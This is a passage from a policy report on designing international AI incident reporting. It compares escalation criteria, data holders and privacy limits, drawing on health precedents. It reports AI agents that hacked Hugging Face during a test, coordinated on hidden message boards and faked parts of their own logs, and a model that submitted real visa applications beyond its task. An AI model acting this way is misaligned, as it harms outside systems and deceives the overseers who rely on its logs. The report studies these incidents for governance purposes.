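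The scale of the attack became public only through an outside investigation in late August by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack.

California received no legally required report of the hack. At a hearing on 10 August, an official of the Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, and no one had estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion, which left only the law's deception category. KQED explained that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. METR reads the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only tests designed to draw out deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's test measured hacking. The outside investigators later found that agents had faked parts of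 their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer, though whether it also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk is debatable. The state gave its answer more than two weeks before that finding, and a developer with a 15-day deadline would have had to answer the same question with no more evidence.

The law's purpose also fits the event badly. The findings in *California SB 53* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025), a copy of the statute, describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, but these agents were being tested inside the company.

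In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the hack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The code of practice has a category that fits the hack, serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline. California's law has no category that fits. But this better category did not produce full reporting. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), OpenAI sent no formal report about two earlier incidents from May. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, independent researchers said that agents had tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems, a public software registry, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Euractiv noted that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident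 must be before it has to be reported, and suggested that OpenAI was reading the duty narrowly. By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked for a stronger Californian law in August. The company had just voluntarily disclosed an embarrassing incident, so it had an obvious interest in its competitors being required to do the same.

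### Eight questions for escalation

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a shorter account of the ten-incident study that the previous section drew on, propose a flowchart for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. It has three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries must coordinate, "alert" that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" that no international response is needed. The person assessing an incident works through eight criteria in order:

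1. *Cause.* Was an AI system a causal factor? Doubtful cases stay in while somebody checks.
2. *Scope.* Does a rule exclude the field, as many exclude military use? The authors propose no exclusions of their own.
3. *Immediate triggers.* Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken the weights of a dangerous model without confirmed containment? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct or shut down the system? One yes means escalate, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
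4. *Pattern.* Does the incident share a root cause with recent ones? If so, the assessor adds up their harm. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for a similar pattern of use and 90 for a similar behaviour in different models.
5. *Harm.* Has harm occurred in a recognised category (5a), and has it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale (5b)? A yes to both means escalate.
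6. *Spread.* Has harm occurred in two or more countries, or is it spreading in a way that needs action abroad to contain?
7. *Irreversibility.* Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others?
8. *Near miss.* Would an averted event have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? Two yes answers mean alert.

The third criterion is modeled on the list of four diseases in the health rules. The paper argues that the case for acting before any harm occurs is strongest when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. One example is a thief running a stolen model where its developer can't see it.

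The Hugging Face incident happened after their tests, so it is a fair case to try. An AI system clearly caused it, and no exclusion applies. Whether it met an immediate trigger changed during the incident. While the agents were active and OpenAI had not linked them to its test, the company had no confirmed ability to shut them down, which would call for escalation. But only OpenAI could have determined this, and it did not yet know it needed to check. Once OpenAI had identified the agents and the intrusion was over, this trigger no longer applied.

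The German website and RubyGems incidents and the June Medicare intrusion all fell within the 90-day window for a pattern, but no outside assessor knew of them in July, so nobody could have counted them together. Taken alone, the Hugging Face intrusion did real harm, but probably below level 4. Hugging Face had stopped it, and no permanent damage abroad was known, though KQED noted that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. The intrusion qualifies as a near miss because other developers rely on Hugging Face's files, so a longer one could have caused severe harm. Anthropic and Meta also later disclosed that their own agents had entered outside systems without permission. The incident would therefore lead to an alert, whereas California's law produced nothing.

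In the paper's own tests on ten incidents, the criteria classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. They worked best on sudden, severe events with a traceable cause, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They had most trouble with harm that builds up from many small events. At the peak in January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. A single image scored too low to matter, and the case escalated only after the pattern criterion grouped the images. Even then the score depended on judgement, because the case reached no higher than level 3 in any category on the scale's numerical descriptors.

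Two of the discarded incidents are the sort that a national authority would want to hear about, though an assessor could defend excluding them from an international process. One was an alleged ricin plot in India, where nobody knew whether AI had played a part. In the other, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities to violent chats before a school shooting in Canada. The third discarded incident, which involved a military targeting system, would have been the most severe case of all if existing rules had not put military AI out of scope.

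The designers picked the ten incidents, all of which had already attracted attention. The exercise therefore shows which known incidents a rule would miss, but not how many harmless events it would flag in ordinary use.

### Broad triggers, narrow triggers

An invented example illustrates that second error. Suppose developers log 2,000 suspicious events a year, and foreign authorities need to know about 20 of them. A narrow trigger based on confirmed harm catches 5 of the 20 and one of the other 1,980. A broad trigger that includes near misses catches 18 of the 20 and 198 of the others.

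| Illustrative year | Narrow trigger | Broad trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Important events reported, of 20 | 5 | 18 |
| Harmless events reported, of 1,980 | 1 | 198 |
| Total reports | 6 | 216 |
| Share of reports that matter | 83% | 8% |

An 8% hit rate is manageable if each report takes two hours to check, because the recipient then needs 432 hours, about a quarter of one analyst's working year. At twenty hours each, the recipient needs two and a half analysts. False alarms do the most damage when they lead to public action, such as suspending the model or warning other governments. If all 198 did, recipients would soon stop believing the alarms. Gomez and colleagues similarly warn, in discussing their first criterion, that escalating on weak evidence of AI's involvement could cause needless alarm and erode confidence in the process.

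The number of reports matters less than what happens automatically after each one. Near misses can go into a queue that triggers no automatic response, which adds little burden. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 has a standalone duty to report near misses, and the voluntary European code deals with them only as part of other procedures. To cover them, a cross-border arrangement will have to include its own provisions. Its designers should expect the first months of reports to be noisy, since no one has measured how often near misses happen across companies.

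Precise numbers help less than drafters tend to hope. California's thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion are easy to apply but exclude a wide range of smaller harms. Europe's "infringement of obligations" that protect fundamental rights is so vague that an engineer with a log file could hardly test for it. EU financial regulation falls between the two. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank checks a computer failure against several moderate limits, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours' duration or effects in two member states, and adds together failures with the same cause over six months. Even moderate definitions take time to agree. The United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later had not settled which incidents must be reported (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

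A drafter who cannot wait four years could combine the health model with the staged European deadlines:

- *Always report, with a first notice within 24 hours:* an agent has entered a system without its owner's permission, or has escaped its developer's control; somebody has stolen the weights of a dangerous model; a model has given serious help with a weapon of mass destruction. No harm is necessary.
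- *Report within 72 hours if two answers are yes:* Is the event serious? Is it unusual? Could it affect systems in another country? Could other developers' models fail in the same way?
- *Report every three months, in a batch:* near misses that meet neither test.

The unauthorised-entry item would have covered the Hugging Face hack as soon as OpenAI made the connection, without any argument about damage. It would also catch some trivial intrusions, which is acceptable if the first notice is a few lines long and triggers nothing public. The 24-hour deadline is an estimate based on the health precedent, and a small company without a night shift may need longer. To avoid duplicate paperwork, a treaty could copy a provision of SB 53, whose text in Counsel Stack lets the state office designate federal reporting rules at least as strict as its own.

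When a reporting trigger is too broad, the recipient first starts to acknowledge reports more slowly and stops asking follow-up questions, and reports arrive in bulk with copied wording. When the trigger is too narrow, few reports arrive, and officials can easily mistake that for safety. The test is to check how many of the incidents that became public the reporting party had already reported to the recipient. Of the three OpenAI incidents that Euractiv compared, the company had formally reported one. California lawmakers had no comparable count, and the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

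Drafters can find some of these faults before signing. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, recommend walking through real incidents and asking who could have seen what, and when. In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew of an attack for several days without knowing whose it was, and the developer did not know that its test had become an attack. A reporting deadline on the developer alone would not have closed that gap. The victim also needs somewhere to send a notice, and the recipient must be able to ask every developer at once whether the intruder is theirs.

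## Choose who receives the reports and who holds the data

In the Hugging Face case, neither the victim nor the developer knew whom to ask about what they were seeing. A cross-border arrangement therefore has to name who receives reports and acts on them, and who holds the underlying data. These can be different bodies. During COVID-19, governments notified the WHO, while the GISAID database held most of the virus sequences. Both choices affect what a party could lose by reporting, because that depends on who can read the report.

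### How GISAID works

In 2006, the WHO asked the Italian virologist Ilaria Capua to put a bird-flu sequence into a database that only about 15 laboratories could access. Capua published it in GenBank, an open American database, and urged colleagues to do the same. Many laboratories in poorer countries disliked both options, because a restricted database shut them out and an open one let richer laboratories publish papers or develop products from their data without crediting them. GISAID began in 2008 as a compromise for influenza, and in January 2020 it started to accept sequences of the new coronavirus.

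It works in five steps:

1. A user registers under their own name and accepts an access agreement.
2. A laboratory uploads a sequence with the date and place of the sample, naming both the laboratory that took the sample and the one that sequenced it.
3. GISAID's curators check the record and give it a permanent number.
4. Registered users can download the record free of charge. They must credit both laboratories and make an effort to collaborate with them.
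5. Users may not pass the data on to anyone who has not registered.

The open alternative is three databases, GenBank and its European and Japanese partners, which copy one another's records. Anyone can download the data anonymously and use it for any purpose.

Many laboratories chose GISAID because its conditions gave teams that uploaded within days some protection against a faster group publishing first. Flu laboratories also already had accounts, and once most sequences were in one place, there was little reason to upload elsewhere. Some large programmes, including Britain's, deposited in both systems. GISAID's popularity is therefore only partial evidence that its conditions made laboratories share more.

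A shared database helped an outside researcher spot the Omicron variant in November 2021. Laboratories in Botswana, Hong Kong and South Africa had each uploaded a few sequences of an unusual variant. Tom Peacock, a virologist in London, noticed the sequences and alerted other researchers on 23 November, three days before the WHO named the variant Omicron. No single laboratory's data would have shown that it was already on two continents. The ten-incident study of AI escalation rules also found a pattern visible only in the combined data of several companies, but AI developers have no shared database where an outsider could look for one.

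### How many sequences, and how late

By spring 2023, GISAID held about 15 million SARS-CoV-2 sequences, but many had arrived too late to serve as warnings. *The lag in SARS-CoV-2 genome submissions to GISAID* (Kalia, Saberwal and Sharma, 2021) measured the time between taking a sample and submitting its sequence for about 1.7 million records. The median lag was a little over two weeks for the United Kingdom and nearly three months for Canada.

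These lags include transport, laboratory queues and paperwork, as well as any reluctance to share, so we cannot tell from them how much of the delay was deliberate. They show, however, that a trusted data holder with sensible terms is not enough to get reports quickly. Wealthy countries with little to fear from sharing were also slow.

Kalia and colleagues could do this study only because each record includes both a collection date and a submission date. AI reporting schemes could easily include similar dates. Whoever holds the reports could keep their contents secret and still publish when each event happened, when the reporting party discovered it and when the report arrived.

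### When the holder shuts users out

GISAID has to enforce its conditions, and users came to disagree about how it did so. In January 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking laboratories to deposit their sequences in the open databases. GISAID's defenders replied that many countries shared sequences only because of the conditions.

A more serious dispute arose in March 2023. Chinese scientists had uploaded genetic data from swabs collected in early 2020 at the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. Florence Débarre, a French evolutionary biologist, came across the files. An international group downloaded them and found genetic material from raccoon dogs in swabs that had tested positive for the virus. After the group contacted the Chinese scientists, the files disappeared from view. GISAID said that it does not delete records,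 but that a record can become temporarily invisible while its submitter updates it. When the group published its analysis, GISAID accused it of breaking the access agreement, because the group knew that the Chinese team had its own paper under review. GISAID also suspended the group's access for a time. The group replied that it had offered to collaborate.

Both sides had a reasonable case under the agreement, which asked users to make an effort to collaborate without saying how much effort was enough. GISAID wrote the rule, judged the breach and imposed the penalty. Enserink and Cohen (2023), who investigated GISAID for the journal *Science*, found that the problem went beyond this dispute. They reported that the founder, Peter Bogner, had great influence and that outsiders could learn little about who made decisions. Some scientists said they had lost access after disagreements, and others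 feared they would. GISAID said it suspended users only for breaking the terms.

Researchers who wanted a different balance launched Pathoplexus in August 2024. Its submitters can restrict the use of their sequences for up to a year, after which the data become open. It began with a few viruses, including Ebola and West Nile but not the coronavirus, so it did not immediately compete with GISAID for the largest collection. Governments also disagree about whether databases must identify their users, which is one of the disputes holding up the PABS annex.

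A time limit of this kind may be the most useful idea for AI from the dispute. A developer's log of a break-in is dangerous while other systems have the same weakness, and much less dangerous after they are patched. An expiry date requires the holder to justify keeping the log secret any longer, instead of requiring a reader to justify its disclosure.

### Open, conditional or confidential

| | Open | Conditional | Confidential |
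|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read | Anyone | Registered users who accept terms | The recipient and those it chooses |
| Health example | GenBank | GISAID | Early notifications to the WHO |
| What it protects | Nothing | Credit, and some control over use | Methods, trade secrets, reputation |
| Main weakness | Holders of sensitive data stay away | The gatekeeper can be arbitrary | Outsiders cannot check anything |
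| Suits which AI information | Dates and categories of incidents | Analysis of causes, after a fix | First warnings, logs, working attacks |

In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson make the fullest case for holding evidence confidentially. A government may know that another country is breaking an international rule but not say so, because the evidence would expose its own spies or satellites. An international organisation that can keep a secret solves this problem by examining the evidence and acting on it without making it public.

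Their test case is the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a weapons programme that its inspectors had missed in Iraq, the agency began to accept and protect intelligence from governments. Carnegie and Carson found that governments then shared more intelligence with it and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. But the Cold War was ending at about the same time and Iraq's programme had alarmed governments, and both could have had the same effects. Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), applies the argument to companies that share trade secrets in trade and investment disputes, whose position is closer to an AI developer's.

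Carnegie and Carson acknowledge a drawback of confidentiality. A government that supplies secret evidence gains influence over the organisation, and nobody outside can correct a misleading selection of that evidence. A body handling AI incidents would face this problem constantly, because a few American and Chinese companies hold most of the evidence.

The theory also needs an adjustment, because those governments were informing on somebody else. An AI developer would be reporting on itself, so it would fear blame as well as the loss of its methods. Confidentiality still helps, and the inequality for the reporting decision shows how much. In the starting case (aid 20, loss 100, penalty 50), reporting was the better choice only if the chance of discovery was at least 0.53. Suppose a confidential recipient cuts the loss from reporting to 40, while a developer caught staying silent still loses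 the full 100 plus the penalty. The threshold falls to (40 − 20)/150, or about 0.13. If the recipient has an even chance of leaking the report, the expected loss from reporting rises to 70 and the threshold to 0.33. These numbers are still illustrative, but a recipient's record of keeping secrets matters about as much as its legal powers.

A confidential recipient must still be able to warn people. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO first uses a notification to check the event and offer help. It can make the information generally available to other states only if the reporting country agrees or one of several conditions holds, such as a declared emergency, confirmed international spread, or signs that the country cannot contain the outbreak. It can also speak publicly once information is circulating and people need a reliable account. News from Wuhan was already out in the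 first days of 2020, and on 5 January the WHO alerted governments through a secure site and published a notice.

That model requires a third party between the sender and the other states. In a bilateral channel, the recipient may be the state the sender least wants to see the report, and a promise to keep it confidential from everyone else doesn't change that.

### Where an AI report goes now

The *EU AI Office*, part of the European Commission, has the clearest legal basis for receiving reports. The AI Act requires the officials who handle reports to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. It also allows the Commission to exchange such information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. A cross-border scheme could rely on that clause without new EU legislation. The main weakness is that companies don't always report incidents to the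 office. OpenAI sent no formal report about two of the three incidents that Euractiv compared.

The US government is still working out who should receive incident reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) traces this effort to a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic reported this to the government. The White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, then told developers to disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how developers should report breaches and other incidents.

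A day later, the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices that also create channels for sharing incidents and near misses with them. Their guidance adds a useful category, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and in doing so breaks the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The visa applications would probably qualify, as would an agent's escape from a test environment, but actions caused mainly by an outside attacker would not.

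A defence official may be a good choice for speed and secrecy, but a foreign government may wonder whether the recipient has its own use for what it learns. In 2017, after discovering that its attack code had been stolen, the NSA warned Microsoft of a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly exploited for years. Microsoft issued a patch in March, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to disable unpatched computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. An agency that both defends and attacks computer systems will sometimes want to keep a weakness secret. A treaty that names such an agency as a recipient should also set a deadline for the agency to warn those at risk.

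Reports to a home government can also be slow to reach the victim. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so reporting to someone else would have saved only days.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the one existing group that could ask several developers at once whether an intruder belongs to them. Its members share information about weaknesses in models (such as ways around their safeguards), threats (such as attempts to steal a model) and dangerous capabilities (such as help with biological weapons). But the Forum told a NIST workshop that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and it warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger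 reporting duties. The concern is self-interested but real, because companies' lawyers would soon stop confidential messages to rivals if those messages started a legal deadline. A public enquiry desk could use the Forum as a contact list, but it would need a separate list for Chinese developers.

The *OECD* wrote the common reporting form, but it is not a recipient of reports. Its own incident monitor relies mainly on news reports, and the organisation has no obvious duty officer to read an urgent warning. It could hold the public index of dates and categories, which depends less on members' trust than on consistent definitions.

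### The US–China channel

The United States was the first to raise the idea in public. On 21 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The United States and China held their first AI dialogue around the same time, during trade talks in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, the Chinese commerce ministry said in a briefing covered by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The ministry added that follow-up would also go through the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

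The presidents then agreed on the channel itself, and each government published a short text. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026", a difference unlikely to cause a dispute because the September talks had already taken place. The difference between "SI incidents" in the White House text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese State Council's could matter more. SI stands for "super intelligence", which the White House uses as its name for AI, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure of an ordinary model could argue that the term covers only the most advanced systems.

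By 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The politicians in charge are known, and their jobs create two problems. First, Bessent runs the Treasury, while a defence official is designing the process through which American developers will report. An alert may therefore have to pass from one department to the other before it goes to Beijing, and the two have not published a procedure for that. Second, the dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could stop it. Vice Premier He and Bessent spoke by video on 6 November, along with the US trade representative. The readout in Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) includes Chinese complaints about American trade restrictions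 but does not mention AI.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the US and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. According to EconoTimes, he said the channel covers incidents that involve the notifying government's own models. Read literally, this would leave out an attack that criminals in one country carry out with a model from the other, or with an open model that anyone can download. The public texts give no threshold for sending an alert and no list of examples.

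What happens after an alert is also undecided. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign ministry's server looks much like a state's hackers at first. The channel would be most valuable in the hours when only the developer's government can say which it was, but its officials will also be least sure then. A short agreed message could help by stating that the intrusion is probably an AI system's unintended action, that the sender is investigating, and when the sender will write again.

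The public evidence does not settle whether the November talks took place. *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that the two countries had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation. The account does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may count the technical talks as the promised exchange. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

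Other crisis lines give some idea of what is missing. Operators on the Moscow–Washington hotline, which dates from 1963, exchange test messages every hour, so each side soon knows if the line is down. In health, every state must name an office that the WHO can reach at any time. Neither feature guarantees an answer. The WHO asked China about the Wuhan cluster on 1 January 2020 and received a reply on 3 January, after the 24 hours the Regulations allow. China's defence minister also declined a call from the American defence secretary after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, ABC News reported. An AI alert could go unread if the officials on each channel think the other channel is responsible for it.

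The Wuhan record suggests this line will only confirm what the other side has already noticed. Even that could prevent a dangerous misreading, which may be enough to justify the line. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom EconoTimes also quotes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Monthly test alerts about invented incidents would fit that approach and show whether anyone is on duty.

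### Singapore's pilot

Most information about frontier AI safety comes from the companies that make the models. Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, proposes collecting reports from the governments, businesses and others that use them. According to EconoTimes, these would include serious failures that caused no harm and events that existing rules do not require anyone to report. For example, a hospital could report a model that gives dangerous advice, and a ministry could report an agent that deletes the wrong files.

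Users are attractive as a source of reports because they have less to lose, since the fault may be the developer's, and they want a fix. In the inequality, B is higher and S lower for users than for the developer. But users see only symptoms. They rarely have the logs that explain a failure, and they may blame a model for their own mistake. A pilot would need a way to let the developer comment on a user's report without being able to veto it.

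Wong called the approach "practical and flexible", a phrase also quoted in CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* (2026). Small groups of interested countries could begin, test the process and then decide whether something broader is workable. He also said that exchanges should respect security and commercial sensitivities, which suggests that the reports would be held conditionally or confidentially, but he did not say who would hold them. In their joint statement, Finland and Norway did not accept the pilot or announce its launch.

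Singapore could plausibly hold the data. It has working relations with both the US and Chinese governments and few frontier developers of its own to protect. What counts against it is that people remember the police turned out to have access to data from its contact-tracing app.

### Who heard first about the cryptographic weaknesses

Several governments faced the first large test of these choices in the same week. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Nobody had been harmed, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

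The information seems to have travelled in this order:

1. The two companies told the US government, "promptly" in their words, and consulted it on what to disclose and when.
2. The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).
3. On 2 December, US agencies told the public that American companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, and urged a faster move to newer standards.
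4. On 5 December, the companies said publicly that the discoveries were theirs.

The companies did not name any other government they had told, or say whether Washington had warned any beyond its allies. Every country relies on the same mathematics, so a bank in Jakarta had as much reason to start changing its systems as one in London. The Jakarta bank found out from a notice written for American networks, three days before the companies identified themselves.

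There are good reasons for such an order. A weakness in cryptography can't be patched quickly, and each additional recipient increases the chance that somebody works out the method before defenders have switched systems. There is also a strong case for telling a capable ally early, because Britain could check the claim. It is harder to justify leaving the choice of recipients entirely to the home government. Rich countries made a similar choice with vaccines, and the best-connected recipients got them first.

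Splitting the job between agencies caused some confusion. The three-agency statement found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice on the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but slow to arrive, but a foreign official reading them had no one to ask about the difference. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check what "promptly" meant in practice.

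Most existing triggers would not have covered the event. It was not a control incident, because no AI system had misbehaved, and an official could reasonably say it was not an incident at all, though it fits the OECD's wider category of hazards. A cross-border arrangement should explicitly name discoveries of this kind and keep the warning separate from the method.

### What to write into the draft

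No single body in December 2026 could do the whole job, and a new one would take years to earn trust. A drafter can divide the work by the sensitivity of the information:

- *First warnings* go to a named duty office in each participating country, open at all hours and tested monthly. An office that receives a warning about a system abroad passes it to that country within 24 hours, without the method.
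- *Technical files* go to a holder that no single participant controls, in a country acceptable to the others. Registered specialists may read them, the holder logs each reading, and the files open after a year unless the submitter shows that the danger persists.
- *A public index* lists every report by category, with the dates of the event, its discovery and its reporting.
- *Access decisions* come with written reasons, and a panel outside the holder's management hears appeals. A submitter may correct a record but not hide it.
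- *A second custodian* keeps a copy, so that a dispute with the holder does not cut everyone off.

The mandatory 24-hour onward warning will be the hardest item to negotiate, because the government that hears first could no longer choose whom to tell. A weaker version would let that government delay a warning if it tells the holder why and sets an end date.

If the wrong body receives the reports, the signs appear early. Test messages go unanswered, officials on each side refer callers to another department, or victims learn of incidents from the press when the recipient already has a report. Signs that the wrong body holds the data are that users ask permission before publishing criticism and submitters start keeping their best data in a second database. Drafters should also use the public index to track the time between an incident's discovery and its report. If that time grows while the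 number of reports stays the same, parties are probably still reporting as required but having their lawyers clear each report first.

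## Limit what may be done with the data

Even a trustworthy recipient may hold data that another agency has a legal right to read, or may later find a second use for it. Millions of people faced this problem in 2020, when health authorities asked them to install contact-tracing apps. Some governments protected the data with a promise or a law. Others used an app that never sent the most sensitive data to the state. That protection was the most reliable, but it gave health officials less information.

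### Two designs, and what each showed the state

In both designs, phones near each other exchange changing codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and each phone stores the codes it receives. The designs differ in what happens after a positive test:

- In a *central* design, the patient uploads the codes collected from other people's phones. The health authority's server matches them to users and alerts those at risk.
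- In a *decentralised* design, the patient uploads only the keys that reproduce the codes their own phone sent out. Every other phone downloads these keys, compares them with the codes it has stored and alerts its owner if any match.

In a centralised contact-tracing system, the server accumulates a record of who met whom, while in a decentralised one it holds a list of random numbers. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) noted that Singapore's app, TraceTogether, let the health ministry draw the transmission graph among the app's users. Britain also began with a central design. Matthew Gould, who ran NHSX, the health service's technology unit, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that this first version gave the government an anonymised map of how the virus was spreading.

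### A condition set by two companies

On 10 April 2020, Apple and Google, whose software runs almost all smartphones, announced a shared Bluetooth system for health authorities' apps. Their conditions for using it included a decentralised design and a ban on location tracking. Google's terms generally allowed one app per country.

Governments could refuse, but their apps then worked badly on iPhones. In a memo of 15 June, *NHS COVID 19 App*, Gould and Bailie (2020) reported that in field trials Britain's own design detected 4% of contacts on iPhones and 69% on Android phones, while a version built on the companies' system detected 99% on both. The second version was worse at judging distance, and the officials expected it to be ready about six weeks later, but they recommended switching to it. The government did so three days after the memo. France kept its central design and, according to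 The Conversation, launched without access to the iPhone's background Bluetooth.

Two companies had thus set a privacy rule that governments across Europe adopted. Frontier developers have similar power over incident data, because they decide what their systems log and for how long. A law that compels developers to hand over logs cannot recover one that nobody kept. However, Apple and Google were limiting what governments learned about phone users, while an AI developer would also have a motive to limit what governments learned about the developer itself. Drafters should settle the report format with developers early, as Britain failed to do, but include minimum requirements that developers cannot negotiate away.

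### TraceTogether

The Singapore newsletter We, The Citizens reported that Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for TraceTogether, said in June 2020 that its data were "purely for contact-tracing. Period." Phones deleted their stored codes after 25 days, and users who tested positive had to enter a PIN before their phones uploaded anything.

Balakrishnan's promise about TraceTogether data was wrong when he made it, because Section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation and made no exception for TraceTogether. He learned this in late October 2020, when a member of the public asked whether police could use the data in a murder case, according to Mothership (2021). The government then debated for two months whether to exempt the data. The public found out on 4 January 2021, when Tan (2021), the minister of state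 for home affairs, answered a member of parliament's question in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*. The next day, Balakrishnan (2021) admitted in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* that he had not thought of the code.

Tan (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, told parliament in February that police had used the power once, to investigate a May 2020 murder, and got nothing useful because the suspect's phone did not have the app. The damage therefore came from the gap between what had been promised and what the law allowed.

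Parliament closed most of that gap within a month. MDDI's notice *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) sets out the terms. Public agencies could use the data only for contact tracing, except when investigating seven listed categories of serious offence, such as terrorism, killings and kidnapping. This limit overrode every other law. Officials who misused the data faced up to two years in prison, and agencies had to delete the data after the pandemic. Within the police, only officers of inspector rank or above could request the data, and the Criminal Investigation Department had to approve each request.

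Balakrishnan remarked that adding "subject to prevailing legislation" to the June statement would have avoided the affair. The phrase would have made the statement accurate, but users still would not have known who could read their data. International agreements often include a similar phrase, "in accordance with national law". Before accepting it, a drafter should ask each party to list the laws that could force it to hand over a report it receives, including laws on police powers, court orders and freedom of information.

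Public opinion worsened after the disclosure, but take-up kept rising. For *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools*, Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022) interviewed 4,097 people at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021 and scored the sentiment of the words they used about their concerns. The average score was lowest in January 2021. Mothership reported that in the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and 390,000 joined the programme.

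Those who joined had little choice, because the government was making TraceTogether check-in compulsory at restaurants, workplaces, schools and shops, so few can have joined out of trust. *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 674 users twice and interviewed 12, found trust in government most closely linked to worries about secondary use of the data. Because it surveyed only users, it cannot show how many people stayed away. A company in a voluntary AI reporting scheme can leave or send less, so a broken promise would probably reduce reporting much more than it reduced the use of TraceTogether.

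### Where limits failed elsewhere

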